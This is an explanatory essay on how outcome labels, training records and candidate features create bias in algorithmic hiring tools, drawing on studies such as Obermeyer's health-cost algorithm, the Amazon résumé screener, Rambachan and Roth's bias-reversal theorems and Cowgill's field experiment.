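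Ford and colleagues' meta-analysis has an attractive design because each of its 53 samples measured the same workers in both ways. *Fairness in Personnel Selection*, a later meta-analysis, compared white with non-white workers. The largest of these meta-analyses, McKay and McDaniel's *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance* (2006), covered 97 studies. It also reports the figures from Ford and colleagues and from a 2002 meta-analysis by Chung-Yan and Cronshaw.

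| Meta-analysis | Gap in subjective ratings | Gap in objective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| *Fairness in Personnel Selection* | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| Chung-Yan and Cronshaw | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| McKay and McDaniel, all studies | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| McKay and McDaniel, without one large dataset | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The dataset in the last row comes from validation studies for the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test the US Department of Labor used. It supplied nearly a third of the people in McKay and McDaniel's analysis. Almost all of its measures were supervisors' ratings, and its racial gap was large, at 0.40. Including it therefore raises the average gap for ratings but barely changes the average gap for objective measures, and the difference between the two averages disappears without it.

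*Ethnic group differences in measures of job performance* (Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko, 2003) found larger gaps on some objective measures than in ratings. According to McKay and McDaniel, its gap in job knowledge was 0.55 on objective tests and 0.15 in ratings. Its gap in quantity of work was 0.32 on objective measures and 0.09 in ratings, though those two figures come from only three and five samples, respectively.

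So the evidence doesn't support a general rule that ratings exaggerate racial gaps, but it doesn't show that ratings are unbiased either. The objective measures may also be biased, for example if Black workers get worse assignments. Raters' biases may also cancel out. McKay and McDaniel mention supervisors who mark Black workers down out of prejudice and others who mark them up for fear of a lawsuit.

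*The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings* pooled 25 studies and found that supervisors' ratings tracked measures of actual work more closely for Black workers than for white workers. The same rating can therefore mean different things for the two groups, even if neither group's average is wrong.

In McKay and McDaniel's data, the aspect of work measured mattered much more than whether the measure was a rating or a count.

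| What was measured | Black–white gap |
|---|---|
| Job knowledge tests | 0.53 |
| Work samples (simulated job tasks) | 0.42 |
| Overall performance | 0.35 |
| Core tasks of the job | 0.21 |
| Promotion | 0.18 |
| Absence and lateness | 0.09 |
| Accidents | −0.06 |
| Dismissals | −0.30 |

Negative figures favour Black workers, so Black employees in these samples were less likely to be dismissed. The dismissal result comes from six samples with 1,336 people. It doesn't cover resignations, which most employers worry about when they predict length of stay.

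The rows come from different workers in different jobs, so a single firm can't treat them as its own set of options. They also don't separate real differences from label bias. McKay and McDaniel discuss unequal scores on cognitive ability tests, biased raters and unequal opportunities as possible causes of the gaps, but call that discussion largely speculative. Still, a builder who trains on job knowledge should expect to start from a very different gap than one who trains on attendance. The figures compare only Black and white workers, so they don't show how women, older people or people with disabilities fare in ratings.

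### When health costs stood in for health

The clearest measurement of how the choice of label can affect a tool comes from medicine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers, also co-wrote the argument about hiring.

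Outsiders can rarely see a commercial tool's inputs, its outcome variable and what later happened to the people it scored. Obermeyer and colleagues had all three for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The tool did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of health need. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically.

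The tool predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

Both findings can be true because sick people cost money only when they get treatment. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Any tool that predicted costs accurately would therefore understate how ill Black patients were.

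Obermeyer and colleagues simulated the effect on admission to the programme by replacing the healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then ran a test that calculating score gaps can't replace. They trained three new models on the same patients with the same procedure, again without race, and changed only the outcome variable. The table gives results for the 3% of patients each model ranked as riskiest, using records held back from training.

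| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting its own outcome and tolerable at predicting the others. The Black share nearly doubled from the first row to the last, without anyone having to correct the fitting method or find a prejudiced engineer. Cost was a conventional choice of outcome. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used tools, it had measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

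Doctors reviewed many of the cases, but this barely changed the share of Black patients in the programme. It was 19.2%, and would have been 18.3% if staff had drawn the same number of patients at random from each band of scores.

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own data on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the rest of the model the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84%.

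Sometimes a builder has no better label to switch to. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital data to examine what else might help. They trained two models to predict cost, one with all 150 available features and one with the 128 left after removing past costs and demographic details. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. The extra features mostly helped the larger model predict spending.

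Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove a condition for when this happens. In the simple linear case, dropping a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people alike on the other features, the feature goes with a higher label but not with a higher true outcome. Home address at the invented firm was such a feature, because it helped predict managers' ratings but was unrelated to productivity among equally trained people.

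The hospital result could also occur in hiring, because it requires only a label that understates the truth more for one group than for another. But Obermeyer and colleagues could check costs against blood tests and diagnoses, and employers have no equivalent measure of how good a worker is. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that could identify the least biased of the same three health outcomes from only 1,024 patient records, so it might suit firms with few workers. However, the method can only compare outcomes that someone has already supplied.

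### The Amazon résumé tool

The best-known hiring case is much less well documented. Dastin (2018) reported it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

They said that from 2014 an Amazon team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, built programs that gave job candidates one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models drew on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software and other technical jobs were not neutral between men and women. The system marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and those of graduates of two women's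 colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to those particular terms, but this did not guarantee that they would not sort candidates unfairly in other ways. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them.

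Dastin doesn't report what outcome the models were supposed to predict, so one can't tell which design choice caused the penalty. The predominance of men among the résumés doesn't explain it by itself. Suppose 900 men and 100 women had applied, and Amazon had hired one in ten of each. The word "women's" would then have made no difference to an applicant's chances, and a model trained to distinguish the hired from the rejected would have given it no weight, apart from chance effects due to the small number of women.

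At least three stories would produce the penalty:

- Amazon's recruiters had hired a smaller share of the women than of the men, and the models predicted hiring. The fault would then lie in the outcome variable, if the women were as good.
- Recruiters had been even-handed, but the team compared the 90 men and 10 women they hired with a wider pool of people, half of them women. "Women's" would be rarer among the hired, and the fault would lie in the choice of comparison records. The team did want a tool that could search the web for candidates, so this is not far-fetched.
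- The models predicted later performance ratings, and managers had marked women down. The fault would again lie in the outcome, but switching from hiring decisions to ratings would not have cured it.

In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman favours something like the second explanation. On this account, software that looks for résumés resembling those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. This is plausible, but it is an inference from the tool's results, not a documented fact about its design. The Amazon case is good evidence that a screener can penalise women without anyone asking it to, but weak evidence about labels in particular.

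### Bias relative to what?

One could object that "bias" is only a critic's word for an outcome the critic dislikes, because label bias can be measured only against "true performance", which depends on what one thinks the job is for. At the data-entry firm, if employees share desks, an idle computer costs nothing, and records per hour are a sensible measure. If each employee needs a separate desk, a part-timer's computer stands unused for much of the week, and records per week make more sense. A critic who calls the weekly measure biased against women and a manager who calls it efficient may agree on every figure.

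No column is neutral, as the objection says, but some choices are still better than others, because people can judge an outcome against the purpose they have already declared. The health programme existed to help patients with complex needs. Obermeyer and colleagues grant that cost was a reasonable label, since saving money was part of the aim, but it was poor at identifying the sickest people. An employer who advertises for patient, accurate staff and then trains a screener on length of stay has a similar mismatch to explain. Past hiring decisions are the hardest outcome to defend in this way, unless the firm says its only aim is to save its recruiters time.

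Stating the outcome also lets people who disagree about the job have a useful argument. The experts in the imaginary trial compared first-year with two-year sales, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest doing the same with any other outcomes in a firm's records. People can make these comparisons without first agreeing on what true performance is. In the hospital data, switching the outcome from total costs to chronic conditions reduced the share of costs captured by 4.4 percentage points and raised the Black share of the group by 12.6 points. People can dispute whether that is a good trade, but they know the size of each effect.

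The comparison is limited to recorded outcomes, so a firm that has kept only managers' ratings has nothing to compare them with. Kleinberg and colleagues don't treat an unusual choice of outcome as proof of discrimination, and whether an employer can legally justify it is a separate question. If a firm has ten columns and sixty past workers, some columns will show smaller gaps than others by chance, so anyone who picks the column with the smallest gap should check that the gap stays small among workers whose records weren't used to choose it.

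## Choosing the training data: whose records the model learns from

An employer can choose a sensible outcome variable and still train a biased screening tool, because the training data include that outcome only for certain people. Someone decided which applicants to hire, how to treat them at work and which of their records to keep. Kleinberg and colleagues describe four problems that can result. The first, too few records from a group, is the only one that collecting more records of the same kind would fix. The group's records may also come from a workplace that treated it badly, or the firm may have deliberately hired weak workers from the group. Finally, managers may have chosen people based on something the data do not include, so that those they hired differ from applicants who look the same on paper.

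### Thin records, hostile workplaces and planted failures

Averages are less reliable for small groups. Suppose workers' ratings at a firm have a standard deviation of 2 points. The average rating of 400 men will then typically be off by about 0.1 points, and the average rating of 4 women by about 1 point. The error may help or hurt the women, but a screener trained on these ratings will predict their work less accurately than the men's.

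Even large employers can have too few examples of some groups to train a model on. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied 88,666 applications made to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs such as consulting and data science. The company hired about 0.6% of the applicants, or roughly 530 people, and fewer than 5% of those hired were Black or Hispanic. A model trained on these hires would have had fewer than 30 Black or Hispanic examples from more than three years of recruiting.

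Records from a hostile workplace can mislead even when they are plentiful and accurate. Suppose a chain has two branches, and men average 70 at both on a sound measure of output. Women average 70 at one branch and 60 at the other, where the managers treat them badly. A screener trained only on the second branch's records will score women 10 points lower than men on average, and doubling the number of records from that branch will only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

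Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a remedy for a similar case, a university whose campus is hostile to women. If the builders take records from several campuses and add a column for how women rated their experience at each, the trainer can connect the lower grades with the campus instead of with the women. For the chain, somebody must then decide which workplace to enter when scoring a new applicant. If they enter the hostile branch as it is, the screener will still predict 60 for a woman, which will be correct if nobody changes the branch.

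Bad treatment can affect an applicant's record before they start work. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Word, Zanna and Cooper in which white Princeton students interviewed Black and white people who were secretly working with the researchers. The students sat closer to the white interviewees and gave them more time. In a second experiment, interviewers treated some students the way the white interviewees had been treated and others the way the Black interviewees had been treated. Observers rated the second group's answers as worse. The interview grades an employer stores may therefore reflect the interviewer's own behaviour.

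A firm that wants to avoid hiring minority workers could deliberately create a bad track record for them. It could hire the least productive minority applicants for a while and then train a model on how they performed. The model would predict a performance gap even if minority and white applicants were equally good on average. Kleinberg and colleagues treat this as an extreme case, and it would be expensive because the firm would first have to employ the weak workers. The firm could get the same result at lower cost by dropping the best minority workers from the training data. Both methods leave traces that an outsider can look for by comparing the training data with the firm's full list of past applicants and workers, and with patterns in other firms' data.

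### Selective labels

The remaining fault is harder to detect. Employers record performance only for the people they hire, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Managers usually know more than the file shows, because they have met the applicants and the file may not say how the interviews went. Hired and rejected applicants with identical records can therefore differ in ways that a trainer cannot see. The problem would do less harm if managers relied only on facts in the file, since a trainer could then compare people with identical records. It would do little harm if managers hired at random, because the hired would then resemble the rejected.

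In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) worked out how this affects a model when the manager is also prejudiced. They find that, contrary to common belief, an algorithm trained on the decisions of biased people doesn't necessarily reproduce their bias. Whether it does depends on what the builders ask it to predict.

In a hypothetical company, a manager grades every interview from 1 to 10. Equal numbers of men and women get each grade, and the grade exactly equals the person's later performance. The manager hires men graded 5 or above but women only if graded 8 or above. The file records each applicant's sex, whether the manager hired them and, for those hired, how they performed. It doesn't record the interview grade.

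| Applicants | Grades hired | Hiring rate | Average performance of those hired | Average if the file counts rejected people as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5 to 10 | 60% | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Women, held to the higher bar | 8 to 10 | 30% | 9 | 2.7 |
| Women, if the manager used the men's bar | 5 to 10 | 60% | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Women, if the manager hired only weak ones | 1 to 5 | 50% | 3 | 1.5 |

If the builders use the trainer to predict the performance of the people hired, the screener will give every woman a score of 9 and every man 7.5. The tool will then favour women even though the manager was prejudiced against them, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. Men and women in this example perform equally well, averaging 5.5 across all applicants, so the real difference is zero and the bias is 1.5 points in the women's favour.

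If the builders predict the manager's decision instead, the screener will give a man a 60% chance and a woman a 30% chance, reproducing the manager's prejudice. Builders sometimes use a third outcome, keeping everyone in the file and entering zero performance for those the manager rejected. The last column shows that this also puts women behind, at 2.7 to men's 4.5, because it records the manager's rejections as failures at work.

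The manager, the applicants and the trainer are the same in all three cases. The builders changed only the outcome variable and the rows they used.

### The theorems behind the example

Rambachan and Roth prove that the pattern holds far more generally than in this example. In the hiring version of their model, a manager uses recorded and unrecorded facts to form the best possible estimate of each applicant's performance. The manager hires people from the favoured group if their estimate is at least c, but hires people from the other group only if their estimate is at least c + τ, where τ measures the manager's prejudice. In the example, c is 5 and τ is 3.

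Consider applicants from the disadvantaged group who share the same recorded facts x. Let μ(x) be their average performance, including those the manager would reject. Let u be how far the manager's estimate for a particular person lies above or below that average because of unrecorded information. The manager hires only people whose u is at least c + τ − μ(x), so a model trained on the performance of those hired gives

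score = μ(x) + the average u of people with u ≥ c + τ − μ(x)

For the women, μ is 5.5 and the minimum u is 5 + 3 − 5.5 = 2.5. The women who reach it have u of 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5, which average 3.5, so their average score is 5.5 + 3.5 = 9. For the men, τ is zero, so the minimum u is 5 + 0 − 5.5 = −0.5. The men who reach it have an average u of 2 and an average score of 5.5 + 2 = 7.5.

Bias reversal follows from this formula. Raising τ raises the minimum, and removing the lowest values from a set cannot lower the average of the rest. So as the manager's prejudice grows, the group's scores rise or stay level, while the favoured group's scores do not change.

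The inheritance theorems hold because, when τ rises, the manager hires no one from the group who would have been rejected before and may reject some who would have been hired. The predicted chance of being hired and the average that counts rejected people as zero can therefore only fall or stay the same.

Bias reversal means that a group scores higher under a more prejudiced manager than under a less prejudiced one. It doesn't guarantee that the group will score higher than other groups. If women at a firm really did perform worse on average, their scores could rise with the manager's prejudice and still be lower than the men's.

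The result also works in the other direction. Suppose a manager who wants more women hires any woman graded 3 or above. The women hired will average 6.5 and the men 7.5, so a model trained on performance will favour men. Rambachan and Roth note that data from a firm with explicit affirmative action could produce an algorithm biased against the people the firm tried to help.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated their theorems with police records, where the same logic applies in reverse because officers biased against Black pedestrians search them on weaker suspicion. New York's stop-and-frisk programme recorded more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013, and whether each one found contraband. Rambachan and Roth withheld the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the algorithm. They then deleted some of the searches, in different proportions by race, to simulate officers with different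 levels of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice grew, a model that predicted contraband put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models that predicted the search itself, or counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, put more of them there.

This shows that the effect can survive in real data with many features. But the researchers chose the form of the prejudice, so the result is not evidence that real officers or managers are prejudiced in the way the model assumes.

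### When reversal fails

Four conditions produce bias reversal, and a small change to the example can break each of them.

This bias arises only if outcomes are missing for the people the manager rejected. If a rival firm had hired all the rejected women and shared its records, the women in the file would average 5.5, the same as all women who applied. The file would also have to include the rejected men's records for the comparison to be fair.

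The 1.5-point advantage also depends on the manager having useful information that the file lacks. If the firm stores the interview grades and the builders include them among the candidate features, the trainer will find that men and women graded 8 perform at 8. Sex then adds nothing to the prediction, and the advantage disappears.

This result holds only if prejudice takes the form of a higher bar. Economists call this taste-based discrimination: the manager judges ability correctly but acts as if hiring someone from the group carried an extra cost. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a different case, in which a man feels threatened by very competent women and hires only women whose interviews were below average. In the last row of the table, he hires only women graded 5 or below. They average 3, so a model that predicts performance rates women 4.5 points below men. A model that predicts his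 decisions does less harm in this case, because he hires 50% of the women and 60% of the men. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that other kinds of discrimination, such as stereotyping, may lead to other conclusions.

Finally, the outcome variable must be free of label bias. If supervisors deduct 1.5 points from the ratings of the women the manager hired, the reversal disappears, and if they deduct 2, women end up at 7, half a point behind the men. This condition may be the hardest to meet in practice, because a firm whose interviewers hold women to a higher bar may well have supervisors who do the same.

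Random errors in the manager's estimates are less of a threat. Rambachan and Roth show that, under some technical assumptions, the result still holds despite them. Very strong prejudice is a practical problem, though, because it leaves few records of the group it excludes. The theorem concerns averages over unlimited data, and a firm that has hired three women can't reliably estimate the averages for women.

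Removing sex from the file makes it harder to predict which group benefits. If nothing else in the example's file is related to sex, every applicant gets the average of all those hired, which is 8, and neither group benefits. If other features reveal sex perfectly, removing it changes nothing. If they reveal it only partly, either group can benefit. Suppose a hobby is common among men and rare among women, but the women whom the higher bar excludes have it. Excluding them raises the average performance of hired people with that hobby, and most of the applicants who gain from this are men.

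Correcting for past prejudice through reversal can cost an employer money. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares what a firm would earn from disadvantaged applicants with each kind of model. Profits from the performance model fall steadily as the past manager's prejudice grows, because inflated scores lead the firm to hire more unqualified people. In the example, a firm with a cut-off of 8 would hire every woman who applied, including those who would perform at 1 or 2, and no men.

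Jin also finds that, if hiring everybody would lose money, the model that copies the manager becomes more profitable than the performance model once the manager's prejudice passes a certain level. At the extreme, the copying model rejects the entire group and earns nothing, while the performance model accepts the entire group and makes a loss. A firm that looked only at profits might therefore prefer the model that preserves the manager's prejudice.

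### Inconsistent recruiters as accidental experiments

A model trained on biased decisions can also improve on them because people are inconsistent. The same recruiter may reject an unusual résumé on Monday and accept a similar one on Thursday. Each such acceptance gives the firm evidence about someone it would normally have turned away. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) set out this argument as a theory, and *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) combined it with a field experiment.

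In the theory, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. For example, one might have a conventional background and a 20% chance of passing, and the other an unconventional background and a 60% chance. The recruiter prefers conventional candidates but sometimes makes an exception for irrelevant reasons, such as mood or the weather. The file records who received an offer and enters a zero for everyone else, whether they failed the interview or never had one.

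Suppose the recruiter picks the unconventional candidate in 30 rounds out of 100. Those interviews lead to 18 offers, and the 70 conventional interviews lead to 14. A model trained on this file gives unconventional candidates the higher score, because 18 of the 100 unconventional candidates received an offer, compared with 14 of the 100 conventional ones. If the firm lets the model choose, it will interview the unconventional candidate every time and make 60 offers per 100 rounds, instead of the recruiter's 32.

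Now suppose the recruiter is more consistent and picks the unconventional candidate only 20 times. The file will contain 12 offers to unconventional candidates and 16 to conventional ones. The model will copy the recruiter's prejudice without the exceptions, choosing the conventional candidate every time. It will produce 20 offers per 100 rounds, fewer than the recruiter's 28.

In general, if q is the share of rounds in which the recruiter picks the better candidate, and p₁ and p₀ are the better and worse candidates' chances of passing, the model corrects the bias when

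q × p₁ > (1 − q) × p₀

If the two candidates' chances are 60% and 20%, q, the share of cases in which the recruiter picks the better candidate, has to exceed 25%. If the better candidate's chance were only 30%, q would have to exceed 40%, so correcting a large mistake takes less inconsistency than correcting a small one. Even in the successful case, the correction is incomplete, because the better candidate appears in the file to be about 1.3 times as good as the other, when the true ratio is 3. The file would show the correct ratio only if the recruiter chose at random.

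Biased interviewers can stop the mechanism from working. If they failed two out of every three unconventional candidates who deserved to pass, even a recruiter who picked both kinds of candidate equally often for interview would produce equal numbers of offers for each. If they failed a larger share, no amount of inconsistency in choosing whom to interview would make the mechanism work.

Cowgill concludes that developers who judge projects by how closely a model reproduces past outcomes will tend to avoid the cases where it could correct the most bias. Models fit past data best when recruiters were consistent, but in those cases they can do little except copy the recruiters' decisions.

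This is compatible with Rambachan and Roth, because the two theories make different comparisons. Rambachan and Roth prove that a model inherits bias when its training data count people who never had an interview as failures, as Cowgill's file does. But they compare models trained under more and less prejudiced managers, whereas Cowgill compares a model with the recruiter it replaces. In the example, stronger prejudice lowers the unconventional candidates' score from 18 to 12, but the model that scores them 18 still treats them far better than the recruiter did.

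The two also make opposite assumptions about whether people act on useful information that is missing from the file. For Rambachan and Roth, reversal requires a manager who has such information. Cowgill assumes that whatever recruiters respond to beyond the file is irrelevant to how candidates perform. An employer would have to find out which assumption fits its own recruiters.

### The experiment with software engineers

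Cowgill tested a model at a large company that was hiring software engineers in one location. The company had trained it on four years of past applications to predict who would receive an offer. The features came from the résumés and included schools, employers, skills and word counts, but not names or demographic details.

Over about a year, the model scored some 40,000 new applicants and estimated that around 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of the 800, chosen at random, went straight to an interview. Human screeners reviewed the other half as usual, along with everyone who scored lower. The company hid the model's role from its recruiters and interviewers, so the interviewers could not favour the model's picks.

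Screeners in the usual process passed about half of the model's picks, and roughly 20% of applicants in both halves withdrew before an interview. The automatic interviews therefore added people, equal to about 30% of the group, whom the model had picked but the screeners would have rejected. Dividing the additional offers by the additional interviews gives a success rate of 37% for these people alone.

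They were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than candidates whom both the model and the screeners had approved, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, their output, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted, was 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations higher. The output figures are useful because the model was trained to predict offers, and interviewers could have made offers to the wrong people. Lines of code are a crude measure of programming, but the company reviewed each contribution and didn't reward staff for volume.

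According to Cowgill, the gains came from non-traditional candidates, including women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people without a referral, earlier work experience or a job at a competitor. As the theory predicts, the effects were strongest for people whom recruiters had usually rejected but had judged inconsistently. Interviewers rated the model's additional picks higher on cultural fit and leadership, but not on general aptitude.

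The experiment also shows why a model's weights can be misleading. A model may take points off for inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants if human screeners penalise them more than the model does. In this experiment, the weights and the model's effects on applicants often had opposite signs.

The evidence on hiring quality is stronger than the evidence on the mechanism. Random assignment supports the comparison between the model and the screeners, although there were only around 120 additional interviews (30% of about 400 people). The March 2020 draft identifies who benefited in its abstract and introduction, but its sections on differences between candidates and the role of noise are empty. A May 2026 CV (Cowgill, 2026) doesn't list the paper under selected publications or papers under review.

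Screeners who judged the model's picks independently agreed with 60% of them, excluding applicants who withdrew. When the company told screeners what the model had chosen, they agreed with 85%. If people defer to a model this readily, the decisions used to train the next one will contain fewer of the exceptions that made the first useful, unless the employer adopts an algorithm that gathers new data by exploring.

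### A later test with a different result

Li and colleagues' 2025 study of the Fortune 500 company is the closest later test, and its result for race is much less encouraging. They trained a conventional model only on interviewed applicants and used it to predict whether the company would hire them. They chose not to predict whom recruiters would interview or count everyone without an interview as a failure, citing Rambachan and Roth's finding that models built in either of these ways tend to be more biased against minorities.

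The model picked better candidates by the company's own standard. Li and colleagues estimate that the company would have hired 32% of the model's picks, compared with 10% of the people its recruiters sent to interview. The share of women among those interviewed rose, but the share who were Black or Hispanic fell from 9.4% to 4.2%.

Bias reversal would have produced the opposite result for Black and Hispanic applicants, at least if recruiters had held them to a higher bar. Li and colleagues' data suggest why reversal did not appear. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If strict recruiters had spotted promising people by signs missing from the file, the applicants they passed should have done better later than those whom lenient recruiters passed. In the earlier example, women who clear a bar of 8 average 9, while women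 who clear a bar of 6 average 8. At this company, the strict recruiters' picks did no better than the lenient ones'. The recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that wasn't in the file, so a condition for reversal was probably missing.

The outcome variable, hiring, may also have mattered, because Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of the applicants but under 5% of the people hired. A model that accurately predicted hiring would therefore tend to give them low scores. Prejudice among the hiring teams may explain the gap, or the applicants may have differed in ways relevant to the job. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on managers' discretion and may be biased. They had data on performance ratings and promotions for only a small subset of those hired.

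The two studies' results are the reverse of what Rambachan and Roth's theorems might suggest. Cowgill's model, which counted people without interviews as failures, brought in more minority candidates, while Li and colleagues' model, which didn't, brought in fewer. The companies, jobs and features also differed, so the contrast doesn't refute the theorems. A fairer test would train both kinds of model on one company's records and follow the applicants that each selected.

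A newer field experiment on AI assessment in recruitment supports one of Cowgill's findings. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI captures soft skills and potential that people overlook.

### How far "bias in, bias out" is true

The slogan is a good guide to models that predict past hiring decisions, and to models trained on ratings biased against a group or on workers' output in a workplace that holds the group back. Deleting the obvious signs of a person's sex may not help. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reports that embeddings, the lists of numbers into which software converts text such as a résumé, still encode gender after explicit markers are removed. It also reports that under certain conditions, models trained on embeddings are guaranteed to replicate the bias in the data.

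The slogan goes wrong when people take it to mean that a screener's bias must match that of the managers who produced the records. A higher bar for women can raise women's scores, while a preference for weak women lowers them. A model can also inherit some of a recruiter's prejudice and still reject fewer good people than the recruiter did. Prejudiced people are not even necessary for the fault, since a shortage of records can distort a group's scores too. (The experiment *Biased Programmers or Biased Data* tested the effect of the sample directly, by giving some programmers representative data and others a skewed set.)

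This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' claim that the danger lies in what people feed to the trainer, but it weakens their hope that outsiders can find the problem by examining the stored files. In the worked example, women average 9 and men 7.5 in the performance model's training data. These averages would look the same if the manager had held everyone to the same standard and the women were better. To tell which had happened, an examiner would need the list of rejected applicants and some record of why the manager rejected them. An employer that trains only on the people it hired has little reason to keep either.

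## Choosing the candidate features: what the model may consider

An employer with a sound outcome variable and fair records can still disadvantage a group through the facts it gives the trainer about each applicant. People decide which facts to collect, what to construct from them, and which columns to withhold. The trainer can't use a fact that nobody collected, and it can use the others only in the form someone gave them. Most public argument is still about withholding, because race and sex are the obvious columns to remove.

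### Collecting and constructing

Employers sometimes put more effort into describing one group than another. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine an employer who thinks college quality matters and looks up a published ranking of four-year colleges, but doesn't look for one of two-year colleges or for-profit universities, which Black students attend at higher rates than white students. The trainer can then distinguish graduates of strong four-year colleges from graduates of weak ones, but everyone from a two-year college has the same blank entry. If the other columns don't separate these applicants, the best get the same score as the worst, and none will pass a high cut-off.

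An employer can also collect too little detail about every applicant. American high schools remain highly segregated by race, and minority students attend worse ones on average. If the application form asks for the name of the school but not the applicant's grades, someone who excelled at a badly funded school looks the same as a classmate who nearly failed. Barocas and Selbst described this as a problem of granularity, and asking for grades would reduce it.

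How features are constructed gets less attention. A résumé lists the dates of each job, and the builder has to decide how to turn them into features. Suppose the builder computes the longest gap between jobs. In the firm's records, people without a gap average 70 on a sound measure of performance, and so do people who took time off to raise children. People whose gap followed a dismissal average 60. If the two kinds of gap are equally common, people with gaps average 65, so the trained model will take 5 points off for any gap. Parents who took time off lose those points because the feature doesn't distinguish their gaps from those that followed a dismissal. Women do more childcare than men, so they will probably lose points more often. Recording the reason for each gap would avoid this, but the builder would have to ask applicants a question that many would rather not answer.

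### Why removing race or sex does not remove its influence

Deleting the column for sex removes only the information that no other column carries. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that race, neighbourhood and high school are closely related in the United States, and that a trainer keeps whichever combination of features predicts best. Race may therefore influence the scores even if the finished screener doesn't use it. If the screener uses neighbourhood, that doesn't show that where people live affects their work, because neighbourhood may be a proxy for something else.

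The choice of outcome can also make a proxy useful for prediction. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If poorer people, including many with an immigrant background, live further from work, traffic and unreliable public transport will make them late more often. The company could drop commuting distance from the features, as Evolv did, but applicants' schools and previous employers may still indicate roughly where they live, and the trainer can use that information as long as the outcome is punctuality.

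Résumés contain many clues to an applicant's gender. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) used 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight US technology firms. To exclude the obvious differences between occupations, they matched each man with a woman who had the same degree level and field of study and similar skills and experience. They then trained models to tell the men's résumés from the women's as they removed more and more of the text.

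Each score below is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen man's résumé as more likely to be a man's than a randomly chosen woman's résumé. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Removed from the matched résumés | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 |
| Names and contact details | Word frequencies | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
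| Also hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| The same items | Language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing features | Language model | 0.72 |
| Also the next 30,000 | Language model | 0.54 |

The language model, which takes context into account, recovered much of the information that the earlier deletions had hidden. A standard method for removing gender from the numerical representations of words barely helped, lowering another model's score from 0.68 to 0.67.

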